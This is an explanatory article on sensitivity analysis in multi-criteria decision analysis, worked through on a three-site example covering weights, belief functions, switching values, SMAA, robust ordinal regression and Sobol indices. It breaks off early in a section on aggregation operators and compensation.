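# Testing how far a multi-criteria decision depends on its aggregation rule and belief parameters, and using the test to choose which expert to ask

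## The decision model and the inputs its conclusion rests on

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing among options that differ in several respects, usually when no option is best in all of them. For example, the cheapest site for a new plant is seldom the safest. The analyst scores every option in each respect, gives each respect a weight, combines the scores and weights into one total per option, and ranks the options by their totals. In Britain, analysts may use these methods to shorten a long list of options under the Green Book, the Treasury's handbook on appraising public spending. Its supplement, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), explains the steps.

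The totals are less exact than they look, because they depend on estimates, preferences and a formula that is one of several an analyst could defend. Sensitivity analysis means changing one of these and checking whether the ranking changes. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998) argue in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that, because good data are hard to get, a decision maker does better to estimate everything roughly at first and then refine the figures that the analysis shows to be critical. If refining them means asking an expert, the same analysis helps to choose which expert to ask.

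### The weighted mean

The *options* are the alternatives under comparison, and the *criteria* are the respects in which the analyst scores them. Write v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on for one option's scores, and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on for the weights of the criteria. The option's total is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

This is the standard form in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service handbook. Its scores usually run from 0 to 100 and its weights add up to 1, so V is a weighted mean of the scores and lies in the same range.

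Turning a measurement into a score requires a judgement about how much a measured difference is worth. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points to the score, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Analysts call the curve that converts calls per hour into points a value function. Some skip the curve and ask people to score the options directly, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. This is quicker, but it combines how an option performs with how much people care about that performance, so nobody can later tell whether a low score reflects a poor option or a strict scorer.

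Weights need similar care, because they should reflect how much the options differ on a criterion as well as how much people care about it. Most people, if asked how important safety is compared with cost, will say it is very important. But if the safest and least safe options are almost equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice. The Government Analysis Function therefore tells analysts to ask about swings, meaning how much it is worth to go from the worst level to the best on one criterion compared with doing the same on another. The resulting weights work as exchange rates between criteria. With weights of 0.5 on cost and 0.3 on safety, three points on cost are worth five points on safety.

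Adding up weighted scores is valid only if the exchange rate between any two criteria stays the same whatever the scores on the others. This condition is called mutual preferential independence. It fails if, say, people would give up some safety for money at a clean site but not at a polluted one. The usual sign of failure is a stakeholder who answers a question about trade-offs with "it depends". V also has an arbitrary zero, as the Celsius scale does, so totals can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio. An option with a total of 60 is not twice as good as one with 30.

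### Three sites

Suppose an authority has to choose one of three sites to build on. It scores each site on cost, safety and environment. Higher scores are better, so a high cost score means a cheap site.

| Site | Cost (weight 0.5) | Safety (weight 0.3) | Environment (weight 0.2) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 61 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 80 | 56 |

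A's total, for instance, is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 40 + 12 + 12 = 64, which is three points more than B's. A gains 10 weighted points on B from scoring 20 points higher on cost, and 2 more from scoring 10 points higher on environment. B's 30-point advantage on safety offsets 9 of those 12 points.

So A wins with the lowest safety score of the three. The weighted mean permits this, because a good score on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another. An authority that finds this unacceptable for safety can set a minimum score and discard any site below it before adding anything up. (The example simplifies in one respect. The Government Analysis Function keeps money out of the criteria, totals the benefits alone and compares that total with the cost afterwards. Treating cost as a criterion keeps each site to a single number.)

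A *conclusion* is the statement that a sensitivity analysis tests. If the authority only needs to choose one site to build on, the conclusion is "A is best", and the order of B and C doesn't matter. If it also wants to know which site to fall back on, the conclusion is the full ranking, A over B over C. Triantaphyllou and colleagues give an example of each case. A factory replacing its computer system needs only the best system, while a funder dividing a budget among competing projects needs to know how they all compare. The funder also needs scales with a meaningful zero, because shares of a budget are ratios. For such problems, the Government Analysis Function wants the bottom of each scale to mean "worthy of no investment". A full ranking is easier to upset than a winner, because it changes whenever A loses first place and also when B and C swap places below A.

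### Facts, values and modelling choices

The ranking depends on nine scores, three weights and a formula, which are open to doubt in different ways. Drilling could establish whether the ground under site A can carry a building, but whether safety deserves a weight of 0.3 is a value judgement. The formula, a weighted mean, is a modelling choice. It is one *aggregation operator*, a function that turns an option's scores on all criteria into one total. Other operators can produce a different winner. When Triantaphyllou and colleagues apply a weighted product and a weighted sum to the same table, the two methods rank different options first.

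Research on nuclear accidents makes much the same division. *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* (2020), a paper from the European project CONFIDENCE, lists nine types of uncertainty in three groups: uncertainty about the external world, errors introduced by models and analysis techniques, and the uncertainty of managers, experts and stakeholders about their own values and responsibilities. According to the paper, past discussion gave modelling errors much less attention than the state of the world.

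*Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* says that modelling does not help with uncertainty about values, such as how much extra cost a given reduction in radiation exposure would justify. The people concerned have to settle such questions by deliberation. Sensitivity analysis can support them by showing which values make no difference to the choice and so don't need to be precise. If A stays best for every safety weight that any of them would defend, they don't need to agree on the weight.

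The Government Analysis Function makes the same division among participants. Subject matter experts gather and review the evidence on how each option performs, and in that role they should not express preferences. The weights come from the decision stakeholders, whose preferences the analysis is meant to represent. One person can hold both roles, but an engineer who is asked about ground conditions and adds that safety should count for more is then speaking as a stakeholder.

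Modelling choices are harder to assign to an expert. A specialist in decision methods can usefully explain what a weighted product assumes and where it works badly, but no fact about the three sites would show that the weighted mean was the right operator.

The categories overlap, as the CONFIDENCE researchers warn, and a single cell of the table can contain more than one. A's safety score depends on the state of the ground, which is a fact the engineer can settle. It also depends on someone's decision to give sound ground at A 60 points and unsound ground 10. That is a value judgement the engineer can't settle, even though it looks like an engineering result in the table.

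Experts also cannot settle unknowns that come from chance rather than ignorance. If B's cost depended on next year's steel price, an expert today could only give odds on it. The ground under A, however, is already sound or unsound, and the authority just does not know which.

### Three scores that are averages

Three of the nine scores are averages because each depends on an unknown fact. A's safety score is 60 if the ground is sound and 10 if it is not. The authority puts the probability of sound ground at 0.6, so the average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40. B's cost score is equally likely to be 50 or 70, which averages to 60, and C's environment score is equally likely to be 60 or 100, which averages to 80. Someone with the right training could find out each of these facts. Replacing each average with its two possible scores gives each site two possible totals.

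| Site | What is unknown | Total if it turns out well | Total if it turns out badly | Probability of turning out well | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Safety score, 60 or 10 | 70 | 55 | 0.6 | 64 |
| B | Cost score, 70 or 50 | 66 | 56 | 0.5 | 61 |
| C | Environment score, 100 or 60 | 60 | 52 | 0.5 | 56 |

The average totals equal the totals in the earlier table because the weighted mean is linear in each score, which makes averaging the totals equivalent to totalling the averages. An operator that multiplies scores or takes only the lowest one does not guarantee this equality.

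Averaging also assumes neutrality to risk, since it treats an even chance of 50 or 70 as exactly as good as a certain 60. Value functions describe preferences between outcomes that are certain, as the Government Analysis Function points out, and do not capture attitude to risk. A risk-averse authority would need a utility function instead, which analysts build by asking people to choose between gambles and sure things.

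*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) sets out the conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on utility functions. If someone can rank all lotteries consistently, if no lottery is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else, and if mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes which of the two they prefer, then their choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The example assumes, without support from the theorem, that a 0-to-100 score is such a function, which amounts to assuming an authority that is risk-neutral on the scale of V.

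### The engineer's report on the ground

The 0.6 for sound ground comes from a safety engineer who has looked at site A and does not want to commit to a single probability. The engineer puts 0.5 on "sound" and 0.3 on "unsound", and leaves 0.2 undecided.

Ordinary probability has no place for that last figure, since every bit of probability has to land on one possibility or another. Dempster-Shafer theory, which grew out of Arthur Dempster's work on statistical inference and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, does have a place for it. An *evidential model* is one that represents beliefs in this way. Its basic quantity is the *mass*, an amount of belief that someone assigns to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Let Ω be the set of all the possibilities, here {sound, unsound}. A mass function m gives every subset of Ω a number from 0 to 1. The numbers add up to 1, and the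 empty set gets 0. The engineer's report then reads:

m({sound}) = 0.5, m({unsound}) = 0.3, m({sound, unsound}) = 0.2

*Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning* (Xu and Smets, 2013) uses the same layout for a ship's captain who wants to know how late the ship will arrive. On whether loading problems will delay departure, the evidence assigns a mass of 0.3 to yes, 0.5 to no, and 0.2 to the whole set, which means undecided between the two. A mass of 1 on the whole set represents total ignorance. Probability theory cannot distinguish total ignorance from knowing that a coin is fair, because it would usually assign one half to each side in both cases.

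Two numbers follow from the masses for any proposition X. *Belief* adds up the masses that lie wholly inside X, and *plausibility* adds up all the masses that overlap with it:

Bel(X) = sum of m(Y) over all sets Y contained in X

Pl(X) = sum of m(Y) over all sets Y that share a member with X = 1 − Bel(not X)

For sound ground, belief is 0.5 and plausibility is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is also 1 minus the 0.3 on unsound. Denœux reads belief as the probability that the evidence implies the proposition, and plausibility as the probability that the evidence does not contradict it. They are also lower and upper bounds, because any split of the undecided 0.2 between sound and unsound gives sound ground a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The *credal set* is the set of all probability distributions that such splits can produce.

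To work out an average total for A, the authority needs one number from that range. *Pignistic probability* (the name comes from the Latin for a wager) supplies it by sharing each mass equally among the members of its set:

BetP(x) = sum of m(Y) / |Y| over all sets Y that contain x

where |Y| is the number of members of Y. For sound ground this gives 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6, the figure behind A's safety score of 40.

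Philippe Smets, who championed this conversion, argued that people can hold their beliefs as masses but have to act on probabilities, since otherwise an opponent could offer them a series of bets on which they were certain to lose. He also argued, in Denœux's account, that the conversion should be linear, meaning that mixing two mass functions and then converting should give the same result as converting first and then mixing. Equal shares follow from linearity if the names of the possibilities must also make no difference. Linearity alone is not enough, because a fixed 70:30 split of every undecided mass would be linear too. Ignoring the names is reasonable for someone who knows nothing further about the ground, but less so for someone who knows that most ground in the district is sound.

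An example in Strat (2013), *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, shows how much a decision can depend on the way undecided mass is shared. A fairground wheel has ten equal sectors. Nine are visible: four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10 and one pays $20. The tenth is covered and pays one of the same four amounts. Sharing the covered sector's 0.1 equally among the four amounts makes the average win $6.30. Assuming that the covered sector resembles the visible ones makes it $6.00. Suspecting that the owner of the wheel chose the amount, and so assuming $1, makes it $5.50. If a spin costs $6, a player would spin under the first assumption, be indifferent under the second and walk away under the third. The engineer's undecided 0.2 is like the covered sector. Sharing it in proportion to the masses already committed, 0.5 to 0.3, would make the probability of sound ground 0.625 instead of 0.6,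 and a pessimistic assumption would make it 0.5.

All of this uses the engineer's masses as given. An authority that doubted the engineer would first multiply each mass by a *reliability* between 0 and 1 and add the mass removed to "unknown".

### The probability at which the choice changes

Let p be the probability that the ground under A is sound. A's average total is

V(A) = 70p + 55(1 − p) = 55 + 15p

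and B's is 61. A is ahead when 55 + 15p is greater than 61, that is, when p is greater than 0.4. A *switching value* is the value of an input at which the best option changes, so the switching value of p is 0.4. At the pignistic probability of 0.6, A has 0.2 to spare.

The engineer's whole range, from 0.5 to 0.7, lies above 0.4. Even if the authority gave all of the undecided 0.2 to unsound ground, A would total 62.5 against B's 61. Whether to divide that mass equally or proportionally, which decides whether to spin Strat's wheel, therefore makes no difference here. *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* gives the general principle that when every plausible model predicts similar outcomes for the possible actions, not knowing which model is right doesn't matter for that decision. For B to come out on top through p alone, the engineer would have to take back some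 of the 0.5 assigned to sound ground.

The full ranking has a second threshold at p = 1/15, or about 0.07, where A falls to 56, level with C. Between 0.07 and 0.4 the order is B, A, C, and below 0.07 it is B, C, A. Since the engineer's range does not come near 0.07, only the 0.4 threshold matters in practice for either conclusion.

The figure of 0.4 holds only if everything else in the example stays the same, including the weights, the operator and B's average total of 61. If B's cost score turned out to be 70, B's total would be 66, and A would need a p above 11/15, or about 0.73. That is more than the engineer's report allows, even if all of the undecided mass is assigned to sound ground.

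## Testing the weights and scores

The threshold of 0.4 for the probability of sound ground came from changing one input and holding the rest fixed. An analyst can do the same for each of the nine scores and three weights. Several inputs may be wrong at once, though, which is harder to test.

The analyst first writes down the conclusion to be tested, either "A is best" or the full ranking, and then gives each input a range and a reason for that range. Site A's safety score might range between the two values it could turn out to have, and the safety weight between the lowest and highest figures that any stakeholder would defend. The analyst then calculates the switching values, checks which of them lie inside the ranges, and varies the inputs together. The ranges should be set before the switching values are calculated, because an analyst who already knows that A loses its lead at a safety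 weight of 0.364 will find it easy to believe that nobody could reasonably want more than 0.35.

### How far a score can move

A leads B by 3 points. If one of A's scores drops by d points on a criterion with weight w, A's total drops by w × d. The lead is gone when w × d equals the gap between the totals, so

d = gap / w

A ties with B if A's cost score drops by 3 / 0.5 = 6 points, its safety score by 3 / 0.3 = 10, or its environment score by 3 / 0.2 = 15. They also tie if B's score on the same criterion rises by the same amount.

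To interpret these figures, the analyst compares them with the ranges. A's safety score of 40 can fall to 30 before B catches up. This is equivalent to the 0.4 threshold, since a 0.4 chance of scoring 60 and a 0.6 chance of scoring 10 average to 30. The true score is either 60 or 10, and if drilling shows that it is 10, A loses its lead. B's cost score of 60 would have to reach 66 for B to catch A, and it could turn out to be 70. C is 8 points behind A and would need another 8 / 0.2 = 40 points on environment to catch up, but that would take its environment score to 120 on a scale that ends at 100, so no finding about C's environment could put C first on its own.

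If the ground under A is unsound, B's cost turns out badly and C's environment turns out well, the totals for A, B and C are 55, 56 and 60, so C wins. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 if the three facts are independent. Changing one score at a time never reveals this result. In *Uncertainty Analysis Methods For Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a thesis written with water management in mind, Hyde (2006) finds most existing tests inadequate, mainly because a decision may survive each change made singly and still fail when the changes occur together.

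The full ranking has its own thresholds. B leads C by 5 points, so B loses second place if its cost score drops by more than 10. A bad outcome on cost would lower that score by exactly 10, leaving B and C tied on 56.

### How far a weight can move

Weights add up to 1, so nobody can raise one without lowering another. The usual convention is to change one weight and rescale the others in proportion. Let w be the weight on cost. Safety and environment then share the remaining 1 − w in the ratio 60:40, as they do now with 0.3 and 0.2. A scores 20 more than B on cost, 30 less on safety and 10 more on environment, so

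A's lead over B = 20w + (1 − w)(0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × 10) = 34w − 14

The lead falls to zero at w = 14/34, or about 0.412. The same calculation for the other weights, and for C as well as B, gives these ranges.

| Criterion | Present weight | "A is best" holds | Site that overtakes A | Full ranking holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 0.50 | above 0.412 | B | above 0.412 |
| Safety | 0.30 | below 0.364 | B | from 0.067 to 0.364 |
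| Environment | 0.20 | below 0.429 | C | below 0.314 |

Bertrand Mareschal introduced such ranges in 1988 and called them stability intervals. Hyde objects that an interval alone doesn't show how the ranking changes beyond its ends, so the fourth column gives that information. B ranks first if cost has too little weight or safety has too much. More weight on environment never helps B against A, because B has the lower environment score, but it moves C above B at 0.314 and above A at 0.429.

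Proportional rescaling is only one possible convention. A would lose its lead at a safety weight of 0.36 if all the extra weight came from cost, and at 0.375 if it all came from environment. These differences are small but might be large in a problem with ten criteria, so the analyst should state which convention they used.

Where no formula is available, the switching value can be found by trial and error. Hyde describes a halving method that Janssen published in 1996 and considered usable with any multi-criteria method. It starts with two weights that give different winners, tests the weight midway between them, keeps the half in which the winner changes, and repeats. A wins when the weight on cost is 0.5, and B wins when it is 0.3. B wins at 0.4, then A wins at 0.45, 0.425 and 0.4125, so after four trials the switching value lies between 0.4 and 0.4125.

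### The most critical criterion

*A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sanchez, 1997) defines a criterion as critical if a small change in its weight alters the ranking. The most critical criterion may not be the one with the largest weight, although people tend to assume it is.

Their formula for the weighted sum, as Hyde sets it out, gives the reduction δ in one weight that makes two options equal. For A and B on cost it is

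δ = (B's total − A's total) / (B's cost score − A's cost score) = (61 − 64) / (60 − 80) = 0.15

The new weight on cost is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. This differs from 0.412 because the formula leaves the other two weights at 0.3 and 0.2, so the three add up to 0.85. Dividing 0.35 by 0.85 gives 0.412 again. Multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies all the totals by it too, so it cannot change which option is ahead. The two conventions therefore give the same tie but different sizes for the change in the cost weight, 0.15 without rescaling and 0.088 with it. The formula's δ must also be no larger than the weight itself. For A and B on environment, δ is 0.3 but the weight is only 0.2, so lowering that weight cannot bring B level with A.

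With proportional rescaling, A loses first place if the weight on safety rises by 0.064, the weight on cost falls by 0.088, or the weight on environment rises by 0.229. Relative to the present weights, these changes are 21% for safety, 18% for cost and 114% for environment. Safety is therefore the most critical criterion by absolute change and cost by relative change, so a report that names "the critical criterion" is incomplete unless it gives the measure.

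The absolute change is more useful if stakeholders disagree about every weight by roughly the same amount, and the relative change is more useful if they disagree more about large weights. Comparing each switching value with the range for that weight is better than using either measure. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a guide to a web tool for the analytic hierarchy process (a method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons), does this for a choice among houses. The critical criterion is neighbourhood, whose weight of 18.8% would have to fall by 8 percentage points before the second-ranked house overtook the first. The uncertainty in that weight is about 1.4 points either way, so the guide calls the solution stable. It also reports separately the smallest change that displaces the top option and the smallest that alters any part of the ranking, which correspond to the two kinds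 of conclusion.

Triantaphyllou and Sanchez treat scores in the same way and express the change as a percentage of the score. A's cost score would need to fall by 7.5% (6 points out of 80) and its safety score by 25% (10 out of 40). Percentages are riskier for scores than for weights, and points are safer, because the zero of a value scale is often arbitrary. Adding 100 to every site's cost score would change nothing about the sites, but the 6-point fall would then be 3.3% of A's score instead of 7.5%.

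### The nearest weights that overturn the result

Changing one weight and rescaling the rest tests only sets of weights that lie on a single line. The nearest set that gives another winner usually lies off that line. Most of the ten deterministic methods in Hyde's survey search for this nearest set, commonly by minimising a measure of distance from the current weights. They differ mainly in how they set up the problem and what they report to the decision maker.

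The simplest measure adds up the sizes of the changes. Mareschal and Wolters (1995) used it to find the smallest modification of the weights that puts a chosen option first, which is a linear programming problem that a computer can solve easily. With three sites, it can be solved by hand. Each unit of weight on cost adds 20 points to A's lead over B, and each unit on safety subtracts 30, so moving weight from cost to safety reduces the lead by 50 points per unit. A lead of 3 points disappears after a move of 3/50 = 0.06. At weights of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, A and B both total 61.6. Straight-line distance gives slightly different weights of 0.457, 0.364 and 0.179, but the practical conclusion is the same. B wins if safety gains about 0.06, taken mostly from cost.

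The smallest change in weights that brings C level with A is moving 0.16 from cost to environment. A and C then both score 60.8, and B scores 59.4. B is therefore A's closest competitor, since C needs a change more than twice as large to tie with A.

To find weights that put C first, the search has to require that C beat every other site, because a third site may still lead when C ties with A. By straight-line distance, the nearest weights at which C equals A are about 0.329, 0.357 and 0.314. A and C then both total 59.4, but B totals 60.4. Hyde makes the same point about a procedure that Jessop tested in 2004, in which the option under examination need not come out best.

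Ringuest added a second test in 1997. Under this test, a decision is insensitive only if no other option can win unless the order of the weights changes. A fails this test against B, since the weights 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 still put cost above safety and safety above environment. The test is useful because people are often surer of the order of the weights than of their exact values.

In 1998, Guillen and colleagues proposed a single index for how far all the weights would have to move to produce a tie. The index is A's lead divided by what the lead would be if every weighted difference were in A's favour: (10 − 9 + 2) / (10 + 9 + 2) = 3/21, or about 0.14. Cutting the cost and environment weights by about 14% and raising the safety weight by the same percentage therefore produces a tie. Hyde considers it a fundamental flaw that the altered weights no longer add up to 1. That seems too harsh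 for a weighted mean, because dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1 again without changing the ranking.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all these methods vary the weights but keep the scores fixed. Hyde's own method varies both together, within upper and lower bounds on each, and searches for the smallest combined change that makes two options equal.

### Varying all the weights at once

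The nearest overturning weights show how small a change in the weights would overturn the decision, but not what share of the possible weights would overturn it. To estimate that share, Butler and colleagues (1997), in *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models*, varied all the weights together at random. A computer draws many sets of weights, ranks the options under each set, and records how often each option takes each place. Their example used 5,000 trials to compare sites for a coal power plant. The same approach can vary the formula that combines the scores (the aggregation operator), which is also an uncertain input.

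They distinguished three levels of knowledge. With no information, any set of weights is as good as any other. With order information, people agree on how the criteria rank in importance, and the weights are otherwise random. With partial information, the analyst treats the stated weights as averages of the answers people might have given and draws weights scattered around them.

One way to draw weights evenly for three criteria is to cut the line from 0 to 1 at two random points and use the lengths of the three pieces. Picking three random numbers and dividing each by their sum favours middling weights over extreme ones.

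Risto Lahdelma, Pekka Salminen and colleagues developed stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a family of methods built on the same idea. An option's acceptability is the share of the admissible weights that make it best. If the scores are also uncertain, each trial draws a set of scores along with the weights.

With three criteria, each site's share of the possible weights can be calculated by geometry instead of simulation. The possible sets of weights form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one criterion: cost, safety or environment. Each site's three scores sum to 180, so at equal weights every site totals 60. The boundaries between the regions where A, B and C win therefore meet at the centre of the triangle. Along the side between cost and safety, A wins the 40% nearest the cost corner. Along the side between cost and environment, it wins the 60% nearest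 that corner. Lines from the centre to the corners divide the triangle into three equal parts, one for each side. A wins 40% of one part and 60% of another, so its share is (0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 1/3. B and C also get one third each.

Now suppose the authority knows only that cost outweighs safety and safety outweighs environment. The admissible weights then form a smaller triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The boundary between A and B runs from the equal-weights corner to (0.6, 0.4, 0), which is four fifths of the way from the first corner to the second. A therefore wins in 80% of this triangle and B in the other 20%.

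The third row of the table assumes that people's answers scatter around 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. (The figures are approximate and come from a gamma distribution for each weight, the type that Butler and colleagues used for additive models.)

| What the authority knows about the weights | A best | B best | C best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
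| Cost above safety, safety above environment | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Answers scattered closely around 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | about 91% | about 9% | almost 0% |

The scores are the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumed about the weights. The 80% is the share of weight sets in the right order for which A wins, with every set counted equally. It is the probability that A is the right choice only for someone who believes that all those sets are equally likely, and few people believe that.

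An option can hold a large share of the weight space and still lose its lead after a small change to the weights the authority chose. A holds four fifths of the ordered triangle, but moving 0.06 from cost to safety is enough to reach B's part of it. Paradowski (2026), in *From Exhaustive Robustness to Local Sensitivity*, makes this criticism of tests that summarise the whole weight space, and proposes combining two calculations. The first covers the space with a grid of weights in steps of 0.05 and finds each option's most typical value. The second starts from the average of the weights that produce this value, changes each weight by 0.02, and adjusts the others to keep the sum at 1. Paradowski demonstrates the method on six options with randomly generated scores, which shows how the calculation works but not how often real decisions have this problem.

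### Rankings that hold for every admissible weight

C's share is 0% under order information, but a simulation can't quite rule C out, since random draws may miss a small region where C wins. Checking the corners of the triangle can settle whether such a region exists.

| Weights on cost, safety and environment | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
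| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Every set of weights in the agreed order is a mixture of these three corners, and each site's total is the same mixture of its totals at the corners. If one site does at least as well as another at every corner, it therefore does at least as well everywhere in between. A and B both do at least as well as C at every corner, with a tie only at equal weights, so the authority can drop C without discussing the weights further, at least while the scores stay at their averages. A does better than B at some corners and worse at others, so the choice between them depends on the exact weights.

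An option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it does at least as well under every admissible model, and *possibly* preferred if it does so under at least one. A is necessarily preferred to C, while A and B are each possibly preferred to the other. Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, traces these relations to robust ordinal regression, which Greco and colleagues published in 2008, and notes that later researchers combined it with SMAA. The combination makes sense because necessary preference needs no assumption about which weights are likely but often leaves pairs undecided, and the shares give some idea of how lopsided those pairs are.

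*Best-Worst Disaggregation* (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2026) applies the idea where nobody has stated any weights. An expert picks the best and worst of a few familiar options, then says how many times better the best is than each of the others and how many times better each of the others is than the worst. A linear program then finds the value functions and weights that fit these answers most closely. Often many sets of them fit equally well. To test whether option q is necessarily preferred to option p, the analyst searches these sets for the one that maximises p's total value minus q's. If even this maximum is negative, q beats p under all of them.

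The same search can find an option's best and worst possible rank. The worst rank is one more than the largest number of other options that can beat it at the same time. With ordered weights, A and B can each come first or second, and C always comes third, ignoring the tie at equal weights. Brunelli and colleagues also vary the value functions, which are the curves that turn measurements into scores. But their test searches only the best-fitting models, so a "necessary" preference follows from taking the expert's answers at face value.

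### Variance-based indices

When many inputs vary together, it becomes hard to see which of them is responsible for the variation in the result. Variance-based indices, also known as Sobol indices, divide the variance of an output Y among the uncertain inputs. The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, fix X at one of its values and average Y over everything else. Repeat this for the other values of X. The variance of these averages, as a share of the total variance of Y, is the part that X explains by itself. The total index adds the part that X explains only in combination with other inputs:

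T = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is A's lead over B, and the inputs are the three unknown facts. Depending on the state of the ground, A's total is 70 with probability 0.6 or 55 with probability 0.4, so its variance is 15² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 54. Depending on B's cost, B's total is 66 or 56 with equal probability, so its variance is 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. The ground therefore accounts for 54/79, or 68%, of the variance of the lead, B's cost for 32%, and C's environment for none of it. The two kinds of index are equal here because the lead is a simple sum.

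The first-order and total indices differ if Y is 1 when C is best and 0 otherwise, because C is best only if all three facts turn out in its favor. The first-order indices are then 0.17 for A's ground and 0.11 each for B's cost and C's environment, and the remaining 0.61 of the variance comes from combinations of these facts. The total index for A's ground is 0.67, about four times its first-order index.

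The choice of output can completely change how important an input appears. If Y is 1 when A is best and 0 otherwise, the state of the ground explains all the variance, because A beats both rivals on sound ground whatever else happens and loses to B on unsound ground even if B's cost turns out badly. B's cost, which accounted for nearly a third of the variance of the lead, now has an index of zero. An analyst should therefore choose an output that matches the conclusion, but even then variance is a poor guide to what to ask an expert.

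Weights pose a further difficulty because the standard division of variance assumes independent inputs, and weights that must add up to 1 are not independent. Shekhovtsov and Wątróbski (2025) still see a role for Sobol indices in measuring the overall importance of criteria, arguing that stability intervals and scenarios often miss much of the variability in a model. They concentrate on COMET, which builds its model from judgements about characteristic reference options.

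Conejero, Preciado and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Data Driven Decision Making to rank Vocational and Educational Training Programs*, compared the correlation ratio, a variance-based measure closely related to the first-order index, with a simpler alternative. They used more than 28,000 student records to rank training programmes in the Spanish region of Extremadura on eight criteria, such as the time graduates took to find a first job in their field. The simpler method uses best and worst cases to measure how much each criterion can influence the ranking. It needs no starting weights, so a panel of experts can see which criteria are sensitive before settling the weights.

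### Practice and common mistakes

For a long time, few analysts used formal methods to test the weights and scores. Hyde reviewed published applications in 2006 and found that most tested the result informally or not at all. Only one, a comparison of nine water crossings on ten criteria, appeared to use any of the 13 formal methods in the survey. The most cited of these methods had 34 citations, generally from papers proposing another method. Hyde attributes the low use partly to how the methods were presented, with many equations, undefined parameters and little information about software.

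Więckowski and Sałabun (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis approaches in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected 250 works that apply sensitivity analysis to multi-criteria problems. They sorted the techniques into categories, including ones that test whether a ranking is stable and ones that track changes in how desirable each option is, and they say sensitivity analysis has become fundamental to the field. Much has clearly changed since 2006. But because they selected works that contain a sensitivity analysis, we can't tell from their sample what proportion of all multi-criteria decisions get one, or whether the ranges used were sensible.

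Sensitivity tests can also be used to shrink a model in a controlled way. Baczkiewicz, Watrobski and colleagues (2026) do this for offshore wind farms, because models with very many criteria are hard to follow and more sensitive. They measure how strongly each criterion distinguishes the projects, and combine this with a sensitivity analysis that excludes criteria by percentile.

The most common mistake is to change only one input at a time. If A's cost score is 76 instead of 80, A's lead shrinks to 1 point. If the score stays at 80 but the weight on cost is 0.45, with the other weights rescaled, A leads by 1.3 points. A stays ahead in both tests, but if both changes are right, B wins by half a point.

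Another mistake is to give every input the same percentage range, which ignores what is known about each one. With 10% either way, all three weights pass when tested singly. A's safety score also passes, because it falls only from 40 to 36 and the switching value is 30. A's cost score fails, because it falls from 80 to 72 and the switching value is 74. The two scores' results are the wrong way round, because nobody in the example doubts A's cost score, whereas its safety score may turn out to be 10.

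An analyst can also get a stable result by choosing ranges that produce one. For the three sites, A remains best when any one weight changes by 0.06 and the other weights are rescaled in proportion. But moving 0.06 directly from cost to safety produces a tie, and a stakeholder who wants a safety weight of 0.4 would choose B. If the analyst publishes the switching values next to the ranges, with the reason for each range, that stakeholder can see that the claim of stability does not apply to the weights they prefer.

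## Testing the aggregation operator

All the tests so far have kept the weighted mean and changed its inputs. Under that operator, a low cost makes up for poor safety at a fixed rate, however poor the safety gets. The authority may accept this rate for a small shortfall in safety but refuse it for a large one. If so, the weighted mean misrepresents the authority's preferences, and better estimates of the scores won't correct that.

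An analyst can vary an aggregation operator much like a weight. The weighted mean belongs to several families of operators, each with a parameter that controls how the scores combine. The analyst varies this parameter and looks for the value at which the best site changes.

### Compensation

*Compensation* is the extent to which a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several statistics about a country into one number, gives the example of a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both have an ordinary average of 6, so the first country's high score fully makes up for its three low ones. Their geometric means (here, the fourth root of the product of the scores) are 2.14 and 6, so under that rule the high score only partly makes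 up for the low ones.

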